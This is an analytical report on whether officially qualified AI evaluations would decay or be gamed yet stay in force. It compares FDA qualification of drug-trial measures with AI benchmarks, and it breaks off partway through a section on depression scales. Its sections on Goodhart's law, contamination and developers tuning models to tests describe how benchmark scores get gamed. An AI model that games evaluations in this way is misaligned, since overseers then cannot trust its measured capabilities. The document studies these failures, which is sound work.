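# Would officially qualified AI evaluations become obsolete or gameable and still stay in force?

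## What it means to qualify a measurement, and how measurements go bad

Qualification is a regulator's formal finding that anyone may rely on a particular measuring tool for a stated purpose without justifying it again each time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs such a scheme for tools used in drug development. A government could do the same for AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, so that developers and officials could rely on the same tests. The risk is that developers would train their systems toward those tests until the scores meant little, and that the tests would stay in force after researchers had built better ones.

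Regulators depend on measuring tools because the outcomes they care about are often slow or dangerous to observe directly. Doctors prescribe osteoporosis drugs to prevent broken bones, but few people in a trial break a bone in any given year. A trial that counts fractures therefore typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants, often runs for three to five years or more and costs more than $500 million, according to *Proxy Praxis*, a series from the US think tank Institute for Progress. Officials who want to know whether a chatbot would help a novice make a chemical weapon face a harder problem, since nobody can run the real experiment. In both cases, regulators need to measure something easier instead, and somebody has to decide whether it is a good enough substitute.

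### A bone scan and a chemistry test

The FDA can qualify what US law calls "drug development tools". These include biomarkers and clinical outcome assessments. Biomarkers are objectively measured signs of a biological process, such as a blood level or a scan result. Clinical outcome assessments measure how a patient feels or functions. According to the FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Programs*, any company may use a qualified tool in any drug program that fits the tool's context of use, and the agency generally will not reconsider whether the tool is suitable. Without qualification, each company may have to provide its own data to justify the same measure.

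The context of use states what people may rely on the tool for and how they may use it. It covers only what the available data can support. Anyone who wants to extend it has to provide more data in a new project.

On December 19, 2025, the FDA (2025) qualified a bone scan measurement as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials. An endpoint is the outcome a trial measures to decide whether a treatment works, and a surrogate endpoint stands in for the outcome patients care about, in this case fractures. The measurement is the percentage change in bone mineral density across the whole hip after 24 months, read by one kind of X-ray scan. Its context of use is limited to phase 3 trials, the large late-stage trials that support approval, in post-menopausal women who have osteoporosis and are at risk of fracture. It does not cover men or changes over six months.

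The evidence came from SABRE, a project that a group of academics founded in 2013. They pooled data from 52 randomized trials, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*, to test whether treatments that raised bone density more also prevented more fractures. IFP reports that for both spine and non-spine fractures, at least one density measure had an R² above 0.65, meaning that changes in density accounted for more than 65% of the variation in fracture reduction. Researchers often cite 0.65 as the threshold for a strong surrogate. The R² for hip fractures alone was lower, because they are rarer and the estimates are less certain.

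DualChem is an AI benchmark from the autumn of 2026. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, developed DualChem with a center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same knowledge can serve good or harmful ends. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. The company keeps the questions private so that models cannot see them in training.

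DualChem is a proxy for real-world danger, much as the scan is a proxy for fractures, but nobody has announced that it is qualified. An agency qualifying it in the FDA's sense would have to state which AI systems the test suits, how to run it and which decision the score should inform. The agency would also want evidence comparable to SABRE's, showing that models with higher scores give novices more help. No archive of past trials exists to supply that evidence. The nearest substitute is an experiment in which novices attempt a harmless task of similar difficulty, some with the AI system and some without.

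### Four degrees of official standing

A measure can have official backing without being qualified, and much of the dispute over AI evaluations is about how strong that backing is. We can distinguish four degrees of backing.

| Standing | What the regulator has done | What it means for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual acceptance | Agreed to the measure case by case | Must be ready to justify it in each application |
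| Recommendation in guidance | Published advice that the measure is acceptable | Can use it with some confidence, or argue for another |
| Formal qualification | Made one public finding for a stated context of use | May rely on it without fresh justification, or use something else |
| Requirement in regulation | Written the test into a binding rule | Must use it until somebody changes the rule |

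A regulator can routinely accept a measure without having qualified it, though people easily confuse the two. The FDA's *Clinical Outcome Assessment (COA) Qualification Program* states that a questionnaire isn't qualified just because it has supported claims on a drug's label, and that companies can still use unqualified measures in trials. Qualification takes years, and when the FDA already regards a tool as acceptable, it considers whether it could tell companies so in a simpler way, such as through guidance on a particular disease.

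Bone density has gained and lost acceptance as a surrogate endpoint. IFP recounts that researchers used it until bad results with one drug discredited it. From the mid-1990s, companies had to run large fracture trials to win approval. In July 2025 the FDA accepted density in a single case, agreeing that Entera Bio could use it in its pivotal trial. Five months later the FDA qualified the measure, so any company can now use density or still choose to count fractures.

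The degrees differ in who has to act before a failed measure falls out of use. Under a regulation, officials or legislators must amend the rule. A qualified tool can fall out of use without any official act if companies choose another. Habit looks like the weakest of these, but it can be hard to change because a company that departs from the usual measure risks having reviewers reject its trial. Each historical case therefore needs separate answers about whether the measure persisted and whether its official status was the reason.

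### Four ways a measure can fail

A measure may never have been valid for the purpose it was used for. Sodium fluoride, which raises bone density more than other drugs do, discredited bone density as a surrogate for fracture risk. Eight European regulators had approved the drug before a four-year trial compared it with placebo. *Rethinking the Appraisal and Approval of Drugs for Fracture Prevention* reports that density in the lower spine rose by 8.2% and fractures outside the spine became about three times as common. The article concludes that bone density is an unreliable surrogate in general. IFP disagrees and calls fluoride an exception, because it changes the chemistry of bone and makes it denser but more brittle. Almost all other osteoporosis drugs, IFP argues, act on the cells that break bone down or build it up. SABRE's pooled trials favor IFP's view for drugs that act on those cells.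 The episode also shows why a context of use matters, since a measure can be valid for one class of drug and worthless for another.

A sound measure can also be overtaken by a newer one that is more accurate, or that does the same job faster or more cheaply. A faster or cheaper measure may still be worse in other ways. Trials that use bone density scans are quicker and cheaper than trials that count fractures, but density is a less direct measure of what patients want.

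A test is saturated when the systems tested score so near its limit that their scores no longer distinguish them. Saturation is seldom as widespread among drug endpoints as among AI benchmarks, because successive AI models improve so quickly. It can affect most of a test and still leave part of it useful. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong from weak test-takers. They found that many of the biology tasks were no longer informative, but a harder group still separated the models, and recent gains were concentrated there.

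Gaming means improving a score without a matching improvement in what the score is supposed to measure, whether or not anyone intends to cheat. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes how this can happen to a score that was valid at the start. Researchers check the score against existing systems and find that it tracks quality. Developers then build new systems mainly to raise that score. These systems differ from the ones in the original check, so that check provides little evidence that the score tracks their quality. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, compare this to teaching to the test and warn that a benchmark may end up measuring familiarity with its own structure.

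Contamination is a weakness of this kind that is special to AI evaluations. It occurs when a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. Developers train models on vast amounts of web text, so a public test can get in by accident. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination.

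The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how these failures can occur together. It consists of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). OpenAI published it in August 2024, and it became a standard figure in announcements of new models. OpenAI gave it up in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining problems were too hard for the models or broken. Its staff audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved everything correctly might therefore have scored only about 84%, so the apparent slowdown was partly saturation at a hidden ceiling.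 The benchmark was also contaminated, since models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, as Landgrebe and Smith note.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about failing measures came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by setting targets for monetary measures that had a stable relationship with it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that in most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

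Of the four failures, the law covers only gaming. It does not cover a measure that someone has improved upon, or saturation, since scores can reach the top of a test because systems have actually become better at the task. It also does not explain a measure that was never valid. The fluoride case resembles gaming because bone density rose without any gain in strength, but density had never tracked fractures for that type of drug, so pressure on the measure could not have made it invalid.

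*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant, who distinguish collapse through selection, causal intervention and adversarial behavior. Selecting the top scorers also selects those whose scores happen to be too high. An intervention can change the score without furthering the goal. An adversary exploits the measure for its own purposes.

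How bad the damage gets depends on the errors in the measure, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works this out mathematically. Write a score as

score = goal + discrepancy

where the discrepancy is whatever the score picks up besides the goal. If discrepancies follow the normal bell curve, very large ones are extremely rare, and the law is very weak: pushing the score higher brings little harm. If large discrepancies are much more common than the bell curve allows, the very highest scores may consist mostly of discrepancy. The law can then become strong, which means that further optimization of the score makes the real goal worse. Goodhart's law is therefore a tendency whose force varies, and a regulator would need to know something about a test's errors before predicting how it would hold up as a target.

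### Lock-in

Measures often fail, and a failure that people soon correct does limited harm. Lock-in is the continued official use of a failed measure after a better one exists, because changing it would take a lot of money or effort or because nobody is obliged to change it. SWE-bench Verified failed in several ways but was not locked in. OpenAI dropped it 18 months after publishing it and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The company didn't need a regulator's permission, and no rule obliged anyone else to keep reporting the old score.

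The fracture trials of 1995 to 2025 are harder to classify. SABRE had completed its main analysis by 2018, yet companies generally still had to count fractures until the end of 2025. Someone who cares most about cost and speed could call those seven years lock-in, but someone who cares most about measuring fractures directly would say that the better measure stayed in place while the FDA checked a cheaper one. IFP blames the delay on scattered data and thin funding as well as the agency's slow procedure, so official status explains at most part of it.

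### Where frontier AI evaluations stand

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have formally qualified an evaluation for frontier AI models, the most capable ones, in the sense used here. The closest thing to an official frontier test is a classified US process for benchmarking the hacking abilities of AI models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies in June to develop it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold to become "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the scheme to create a licensing requirement.

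*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on August 3 that the administration had settled the details of the tests, though the official did not describe the metrics. The White House had still not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. The most important difference from qualification is that a developer cannot run a classified test and cite the result as settled evidence. Outsiders cannot check the test either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, and proposes that federally funded research centers act as independent assessors.

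NIST's public work is at an earlier stage. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft framework from August that helps organizations build their own evaluations instead of relying on a single fixed test. NIST has also launched a voluntary program that tests models on hidden data to limit contamination, starting with image analysis. On November 24 it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI helps people, which is open for comment until February 22.

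China may move toward a more official test. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that a research center under the industry ministry was recruiting companies and experts to build a benchmark covering 31 safety risks. The center wants a standardized testing platform to support companies' compliance. The benchmark could become advice, a permitted tool or a compulsory test, depending on what consequences regulators later attach to the scores.

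## Three positions on giving AI evaluations official status

Researchers disagree about whether a government should give any AI evaluation official status, and how much. Critics of official tests argue that the status would make a test hard to update and encourage developers to game it. Advocates of qualification argue that unreviewed tests are the greater danger, and that a formal review with the power to withdraw a test's status would be an improvement. Advocates of flexible duties want the law to state what developers must achieve and to leave the choice of tests to someone who can act faster than a legislature. Few authors hold any of these positions in full, because most write more generally about benchmarks, AI regulation or drug tools.

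### The case that official status freezes and corrupts tests

The critics' argument has four premises. A fixed test becomes less useful as AI systems improve. Official status makes a good score worth more money, so developers work harder to raise their scores. Once a test has a record of results, everyone is reluctant to change it. Nobody earns enough from replacing the test to justify the work. If all four hold, a government that qualified a test would be endorsing a measure that gets worse while becoming harder to remove.

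Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a formal account of how tests wear out. They split the discrepancy between a benchmark score and a system's real quality into bias and noise:

score = quality + bias + noise ÷ validity

Bias is the predictable part of a benchmark's error, for example from contamination or optimizing for the test. Noise is the random part, and it matters more as the benchmark's validity falls. Validity depends on the individual items. An item separates the leading systems best when its difficulty is close to the limit of their abilities, and it adds almost nothing if all of them solve it or none does. It also adds less if developers or their models can predict it. If this exposure is measured from zero to one, an item at 0.5 adds half of what it would at zero.

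As systems improve, the useful part of a fixed benchmark shrinks toward its hardest items. Esposito and Zhang call this the benchmark ceiling. Replacing those items takes people who know the subject deeply, know how AI systems fail and can write a question with a defensible answer. Esposito and Zhang assume such people are so scarce that the cost of an item rises ever more steeply with its difficulty. They support this with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. The premium these professionals earned over their main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. That fits the assumption, but micro1 sells this labor, and the data measure what experts earn for hard tasks, not what it costs to keep a benchmark valid. Their model gives the direction of each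 effect but not its size.

A developer can raise its score by improving the system, tuning it to the test or influencing how the test is designed. Esposito and Zhang argue that influencing the design becomes more worthwhile as more depends on the score, such as access to a market. Qualification would raise those stakes. A company can gain without tampering with the scoring if the designers pick tasks that suit its models, leave out tasks its models fail or retire an inconvenient item early.

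Past results also make a test harder to replace. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, observe that a company has little reason to retire a test on which its models look good. A new test interrupts the leaderboard and can invalidate earlier claims, and the people who built the old one have reputations and software that depend on it. Regulators would also be cautious about replacing a test, since they would want to compare this year's models with last year's and to treat companies alike. Qualification would also discourage developers from switching to a better test, because they could use the qualified one without justifying it but might have to argue for the alternative.

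The last premise is that a good benchmark helps regulators, customers and rival developers, most of whom pay nothing for it. Esposito and Zhang express this as the fraction of the social benefit that the benchmark's producer can capture. A producer that captured a tenth would stop investing once another dollar of work brought society less than ten dollars of value. The shortfall matters more as models improve, because benchmarks then need harder items, which cost more.

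In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that a benchmark gains authority through repeated use, until it becomes a standard and people treat its score as the truth about a system. Their example is RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce hateful text. It became an accepted measure of toxicity even though its scoring relies on Perspective API, an automated tool that has known biases and is due to shut down. They argue that law can entrench this authority, and point to Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which concerns the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. Users and the public then have to take the scores on trust, because they can't contest how the evaluators produced them.

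Both pairs of authors want governments involved in testing. Esposito and Zhang want publicly funded institutes that keep live test items secret and publish their procedures. Branford and Kraft want regulators to require evaluations that are local, specific to a use and regularly repeated, under democratic oversight. Their premises count most against a single fixed test with general authority.

Critics also have to show more than that benchmarks decay. They have to show that official status makes tests decay faster or stay in use longer after they have decayed. RealToxicityPrompts became an entrenched standard without any regulator qualifying it, and San Joaquin and colleagues blame inertia partly on the lack of any regulatory requirement to reassess benchmarks.

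### The case that qualification is the remedy

No author appears to have proposed FDA-style qualification of AI evaluations by name. Several have proposed parts of it, and drug specialists have made the general case for qualifying tools. The strongest argument for qualifying AI evaluations combines those partial proposals with the drug specialists' case.

The case for qualifying tests begins with the ones people already rely on. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave none, and a little under half came with no reported argument or evidence that they measured it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) compares a benchmark score reported without evidence of its reliability to a clinical measurement reported without data on the instrument. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) says benchmarks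 should meet the same demands for transparency, fairness and explainability as AI systems. If a government declined to qualify any test, developers would still run tests and officials would still read the results, but the officials would have less idea of how far to trust them.

A context of use would limit the damage a weak test could do. An agency that qualified a chemistry benchmark might let developers use a low score as evidence that a model gives novices little help with one class of weapon. The score would not count as evidence that the model is safe in general. Today a developer can publish a score and let readers draw that wider conclusion.

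Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) describes another purpose of qualification, which is to make a summary of the evidence public so that later work can build on it. When the FDA accepts a biomarker for one product only, much of the evidence stays inside that company's program. The lessons of failed programs are often lost, and people may blame a biomarker for a failure that the trial's design caused. AI developers who each run their own private evaluations have much the same problem.

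Qualification also makes someone responsible for withdrawing a test. US law allows the FDA to rescind a qualification, and San Joaquin and colleagues propose something close to this for AI. They want the EU's AI Office to review benchmarks for safety-critical abilities, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, and publish a list of those that people should stop using in full or in part. Grounds for listing a benchmark would include saturation, contamination, too many errors in the answer key and tasks that no longer matter. Each entry would give reasons, a timetable and a replacement if one exists. Developers selling models in the EU would have to update their published reports, and anyone who disagreed could appeal. The proposal covers only half of what qualification involves, because the AI Office would not certify benchmarks.

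*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, adds that regulators should build a private collection of evaluations. Regulators would learn from running them and could check whether companies' experiments were reliable. Agencies that only read others' results would find it hard to judge when a qualified test had become obsolete or gameable.

The drug program offers limited support for this approach. Friends of Cancer Research count 61 biomarker projects that had entered the program by July 2025, 8 of which had achieved qualification. Companies were also unsure whether FDA reviewers would accept a qualified biomarker without asking for more evidence, which is the main question qualification is meant to settle. The group blames the way the program works and does not question its purpose. Its working group came largely from drug companies, which would benefit from faster reviews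 and reusable tools, so it would be expected to favor repairing the program over abolishing it.

The group's main proposed fix is for the FDA to recognize evidence in stages. The agency would first accept that an instrument measures reliably, then that the biomarker is scientifically credible, then that companies can use it for limited purposes, and finally that they can use it across many drug programs. The full system would need a new law from Congress. The group also wants to separate a biomarker from the instrument that measures it. If a laboratory moves to a newer method of reading DNA, it should have to show that the new method measures accurately, but not that the biomarker still predicts the disease. An AI agency could likewise qualify a well-defined ability and allow the questions that test it to change.

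Even the repaired version leaves private sponsors with too little incentive. Friends of Cancer Research note that the sponsors of a qualified biomarker bear the costs while everybody gets the evidence, and Esposito and Zhang find the same shortage of private incentive in benchmarks. Somebody would have to fund both the first review and each replacement.

### The case for fixing duties and leaving the test open

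Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from principles, such as a requirement to drive safely. A rule specifies the behavior, so people can know in advance whether it is legal, while a principle leaves them to work out what it requires. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to frontier AI. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage companies to satisfy the wording rather than the purpose. Principles adapt better but are harder to enforce, and they leave regulators and companies more room to disagree. Most laws fall somewhere between the two, and the right balance can differ from one requirement to the next.

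An evaluation duty can take several forms along this range. The most abstract form requires developers to use adequate methods to test their systems. A more specific form lists the abilities to test, requires outside testers and requires the results to inform release decisions. The most specific form prescribes the tests themselves. Schuett and colleagues recommend staying near the abstract end for now.

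Their main reason is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A model may fail a task with a plain prompt but succeed when testers give it tools, better instructions or some extra training. The best technique differs between models, and a developer's staff usually know their own model best. If a regulator fixed the method, its tests could measure how well an outdated technique worked. Schuett and colleagues give this advice to standards bodies as well as to legislatures and regulators, so they are more cautious than people who would let a standards committee choose the test.

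They also advise that, in general, the people who fill in the details of a duty should have relevant expertise and interests that match the public's, and be able to change the details as often as necessary. Legislation usually takes longest to update, but voluntary standards can also be slow when many parties have to agree. A regulator that delegates the work should keep enough control to take it back, particularly if industry dominates the standards body.

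The recommendation depends on assumptions that Schuett and colleagues state openly. They assume that the risks are changing quickly and poorly understood, that safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's own practices are adequate, and that developers can tolerate some uncertainty. Anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules. Schuett and colleagues expect rules to become more suitable over time.

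Schuett and colleagues also accept that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. This assumption is in tension with their others, since by their own criteria it favors either specific rules or close oversight. They choose oversight and urge governments to build up expertise quickly. Without that expertise, an abstract duty would let developers choose their own tests with nobody able to object. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly describes the EU's AI Act as a law that makes evaluation compulsory but leaves providers to define what it means technically. Independent assessors of the kind the Federation of American Scientists proposes would be one way to keep the choice of test open without giving it to the developer.

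Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, reach a related conclusion from the history of drug regulation. They study approval regulation, in which a company must test a product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Qualification is a decision about a measuring tool rather than a product. A qualified test's score would be worth most when it supplies the evidence for an approval.

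Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs because regulators can identify the product and the company, can see that testing took place, and are likely to notice if someone sells a new drug. Scientists also know most of the harms to look for. Liver damage, for example, has a definition, established measurements and enough cases to estimate its probability. AI meets these conditions less well. Further training or added software can change a model's risks after testing, so a result for one version may not hold for another. They think the most important obstacle may be the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. They compare adversarial testing of AI models to stress tests of banks, which look for trouble in scenarios people have already imagined. Before 2008, the stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

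A general duty can cover a danger for which no good test exists yet. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A law that listed only the benchmarks established at that time would have left these abilities out. A general duty on developers to assess serious risks would have covered them, though the law could not have specified how to assess them.

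Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. They expect regulators to learn what works over time, as drug regulators did over most of a century. The US drug law of 1906 let the government act only once a drug was on sale. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after advances in pharmacology and statistics and several crises. Surrogate endpoints, which now support most or all new approvals in some areas of medicine, came out of that experience. Carpenter and Ezell worry that strong uniformity between countries would limit this learning, because regulators could no longer compare different approaches. Settling on one official AI test early would limit it in the same way.

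Two of Carpenter and Ezell's points favor the other side. The regulator's veto gives drug companies a reason to test more thoroughly and to follow the practices the regulator specifies, so attaching consequences to a test can also improve it. Learning gradually also depends on early mistakes being survivable. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks might create conditions that are hard to escape, which would be a reason to start with stricter rules.

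### Where the positions part

All three camps can agree that today's benchmarks are often poor and that the best ones will need replacing. They disagree on five factual questions, and evidence on each could change someone's mind.

Critics of official tests expect the history of drug trials to show that official status kept bad measures in use. Advocates of qualification suspect other causes: habit, the wish to compare new trials with old ones, and companies' fear of surprising a reviewer. Comparing similar measures with and without formal recognition would help settle this. The case for qualification would be weaker if recognized measures clearly stayed in use longer than the others after their faults became known. If unrecognized measures lasted just as long from habit alone, the critics' case would be weaker. So would the case for flexible duties, which relies on people switching tests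 when the law leaves them free to.

The power to revise or withdraw a qualified test helps only if regulators use it. But few withdrawals can mean that regulators were negligent, that the tests were sound, or that hardly anyone used them. The best evidence comes from cases in which the regulator knew of a serious defect or a clearly better test. Prompt action in those cases would answer much of the critics' complaint, while repeated inaction would undermine the case for qualification. Advocates of flexible duties need to show that guidance and standards change faster in practice than qualified tests, which Schuett and colleagues do not assume.

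**How strongly developers would fit models to an official test.** *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to explore developers' incentives. Six simulated developers divided their budgets between research, safety and product work over 40 rounds, while simulated customers, funders, journalists and a regulator reacted to benchmark scores and accidents. The designers made the benchmarks put more weight on reasoning and coding than customers needed. Developers did not know the exact weights but learned about them from their scores, so scores could diverge from customer satisfaction without any developer trying to cheat.

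Keeping the test items and their weights private narrowed the gap on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. Secrecy stops developers from seeing the questions, but it can't correct a test that rewards the wrong abilities. Dave and colleagues offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and the size of the gap depends partly on how they built it. To get real evidence, researchers would need to compare a model's gains on an official test with its gains on a fresh, independent test of the same ability, before and after the official result began to matter. If both scores kept rising together, critics would have less reason to worry. If a gap opened soon after the test gained official status, advocates of qualification would have to reconsider their position. Equally large gaps on tests that developers chose would count against leaving the choice to them.

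**How fast tests wear out.** Esposito and Zhang describe the process with a second equation:

next year's validity = (1 − wear) × this year's validity + renewal

Suppose a test's validity starts at 100 and falls by 40% each year. Without new items, it drops to about 22 after three years. If new items add 20 points a year, it settles at 50. In the paper's model, validity falls faster as the leading systems improve, so a fixed budget for new items restores less and less of what is lost.

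Advocates of qualification can reply that this applies mainly to tests that rank the leading models. A regulator may only need to know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and questions near that threshold stay useful however far the best models exceed it. This reply works only if the threshold stays fixed and the questions stay secret, and a test that every new model fails in the same way no longer helps officials choose between them. Critics would have to soften their view if threshold tests kept predicting real-world danger through several generations of models. If tests routinely became obsolete before an agency could finish reviewing them, qualification would be impractical, and advocates of flexible duties would have their strongest evidence.

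**Can a regulator build replacement in from the start?** AI has one advantage over medicine here. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that testers can immediately run a new benchmark on the models that took the old one. Drug researchers cannot ask the patients of a finished trial to repeat it with a better questionnaire. As long as old models remain available, a regulator could change the test and still compare this year's results with last year's, which weakens one of the critics' four premises. Writing new items would still cost money, and someone would have to pay for it. If an agency replaced its items on schedule for several years, with stable funding and comparable scores, critics would have good reason to accept qualification, and Schuett and colleagues would accept more detailed rules sooner. If the agency let the reviews lapse once the first budget ran out, it would confirm what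 the critics expect.

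## Two criticised rating scales that stayed in use in drug trials

For years, researchers have criticized the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale and the ADAS-Cog, a test of memory and thinking in Alzheimer's disease, but drug companies still use both. This supports the critics of official AI tests only if companies had a clearly better measure available and the old one stayed in use because of its official standing.

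### Seventeen symptoms and one total

Max Hamilton, a psychiatrist at the University of Leeds, published his scale in 1960, soon after the first antidepressants appeared. A clinician interviews a patient already diagnosed with depression and scores 17 symptoms: low mood, guilt, suicidal thoughts, three kinds of insomnia, loss of interest in work and activities, slowed speech and movement, agitation, mental anxiety, physical anxiety, stomach trouble, tiredness and aches, loss of libido, hypochondria, weight loss, and not recognizing that one is ill. Eight symptoms are scored from 0 to 4 and nine from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 50, though some papers give 52. Trials usually require a score of at least 20 for entry, according to *Hamilton Depression* (2011). A trial's main result is how much more scores fall on the drug than on placebo.

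The scale appeared when psychiatry was moving toward treatments for specific diagnoses and needed a simple way to judge them. It is in the public domain, and its questions were close to those clinicians already asked. After early trials used it, later ones had a reason to do the same, because the makers of newer antidepressants could compare their results with those of older drugs. By 2020, Hamilton's paper had more than 21,000 citations (Carrozzino, Patierno and colleagues, 2020, *The Hamilton Rating Scales for Depression*).

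### What 70 studies found

Seventy studies published between 1980 and 2003 examined how well the 17-item version of the Hamilton scale measures depression. The total score did reasonably well. When two raters scored the same patients, the correlation between their totals ranged from 0.82 to 0.98, although a stricter statistic for agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.99. Totals also correlated with those of most other depression scales. Two meta-analyses found that the Hamilton scale detected change during treatment better than the Beck Depression Inventory, which patients fill in themselves.

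The individual items did much worse. In one study, raters agreed adequately on only one item before treatment (trouble falling asleep) and only one after it (low mood). Some items also mix different things. On the guilt item, a patient who reproaches himself scores 1 and a patient who hears accusing voices scores 4. The second patient is probably more ill, but it isn't clear that he feels more guilt. The weighting is also uneven, since severe slowing adds four points to the total and equally severe agitation adds two. Hamilton gave some symptoms fewer grades because he thought they would be hard to grade, not because he thought they mattered less.

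An analysis using item response theory, the statistical method that Ellison and colleagues applied to biology benchmarks, showed that 12 of the 17 items had at least one score that did not track severity properly. For example, a patient was about equally likely to score 1 on the insomnia items whether the depression was mild or severe. The scale also fits the official definition of depression poorly. It has no item for feelings of worthlessness or poor concentration, and its total leaves out the oversleeping and weight gain that some depressed patients have.

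Critics concluded that items that hardly change when patients get better add noise to the total score. A trial then needs more patients to detect a drug's effect, and an effective drug may appear useless.

The opposite error is also possible, because the three insomnia items can contribute six points, while the average antidepressant beats placebo by only about two. In theory, a drug that only helped people sleep could pass as an antidepressant. Studies of benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, did find lower Hamilton scores, largely because of the sleep and anxiety items. Even so, no regulator appears to have approved a sleeping pill as an antidepressant on that basis. When agomelatine, a drug that acts on the body's system for regulating sleep, came under the same suspicion, researchers checked the items one by one and found that sleep did not explain the result. Regulators and researchers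 could check which items made up the total score, which limited the harm a flawed scale could do.

### The defense of the Hamilton scale

In 2004, Bagby and colleagues called for the scale to be retired. A letter to the journal the following year, *Why the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale Endures*, called this a premature obituary. It argued that Hamilton wanted to record how ill a patient was, not to measure a single quantity. On this view, anxiety belongs in the total because depressed patients are often anxious, whether or not the definition of depression includes it. The letter also argued that a poor match with the official definition is no great fault, because that definition was a convention with little power to explain or predict anything.

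This addresses the complaint about the definition, but not the complaints that raters disagree on some items and that scores have no clear relation to severity.

The letter's other main argument is that no rival performs better. The main alternative is the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, which its designers published in 1979 and intended to be especially sensitive to change. According to the letter, the evidence for its greater sensitivity came from just 35 patients, and a large meta-analysis had found the Hamilton scale slightly better. That meta-analysis was a conference poster from 2000, so in 2005 neither side had much evidence.

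Carrozzino and colleagues later defended the scale in more detail. They belong to a school called clinimetrics, whose members judge a medical scale by whether it can distinguish patients from healthy people, or a drug from placebo. In their view, it matters little whether all the items measure the same thing, and items that agree closely may even be redundant and make a scale slower to register improvement.

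Carrozzino and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep the Hamilton scale but stop using its original form, which gives raters only general instructions. In one comparison, agreement between raters was 0.95 with a structured interview and 0.78 without one. Training also mattered. In another study, agreement on the unstructured form was 0.91 among expert raters and 0.76 among novices. Carrozzino and colleagues chose the studies they thought most representative from more than 35,000 search results, so their selection may have favored the scale.

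One of the defenders' findings also supports the critics. A six-item version of the Hamilton scale was among the best at separating active treatment from placebo, so by the defenders' own test, researchers could improve the 17-item scale by dropping 11 items.

The number of versions weakens one of the main reasons for keeping an old measure, which is that trials using the same scale can be compared. The scale's content varied for decades under the same name, and *Standardizing the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale* (2001) observes that authors rarely made clear which version they had used. According to the 2005 letter, some unauthorized versions had as many as 28 items.

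### Was the Montgomery-Åsberg scale better?

The Montgomery-Åsberg scale has 10 items and a maximum of 60 points. Independent evaluations have found that it measures one thing, unlike the Hamilton scale. If it were also much more sensitive, trials that used it should have found larger effects.

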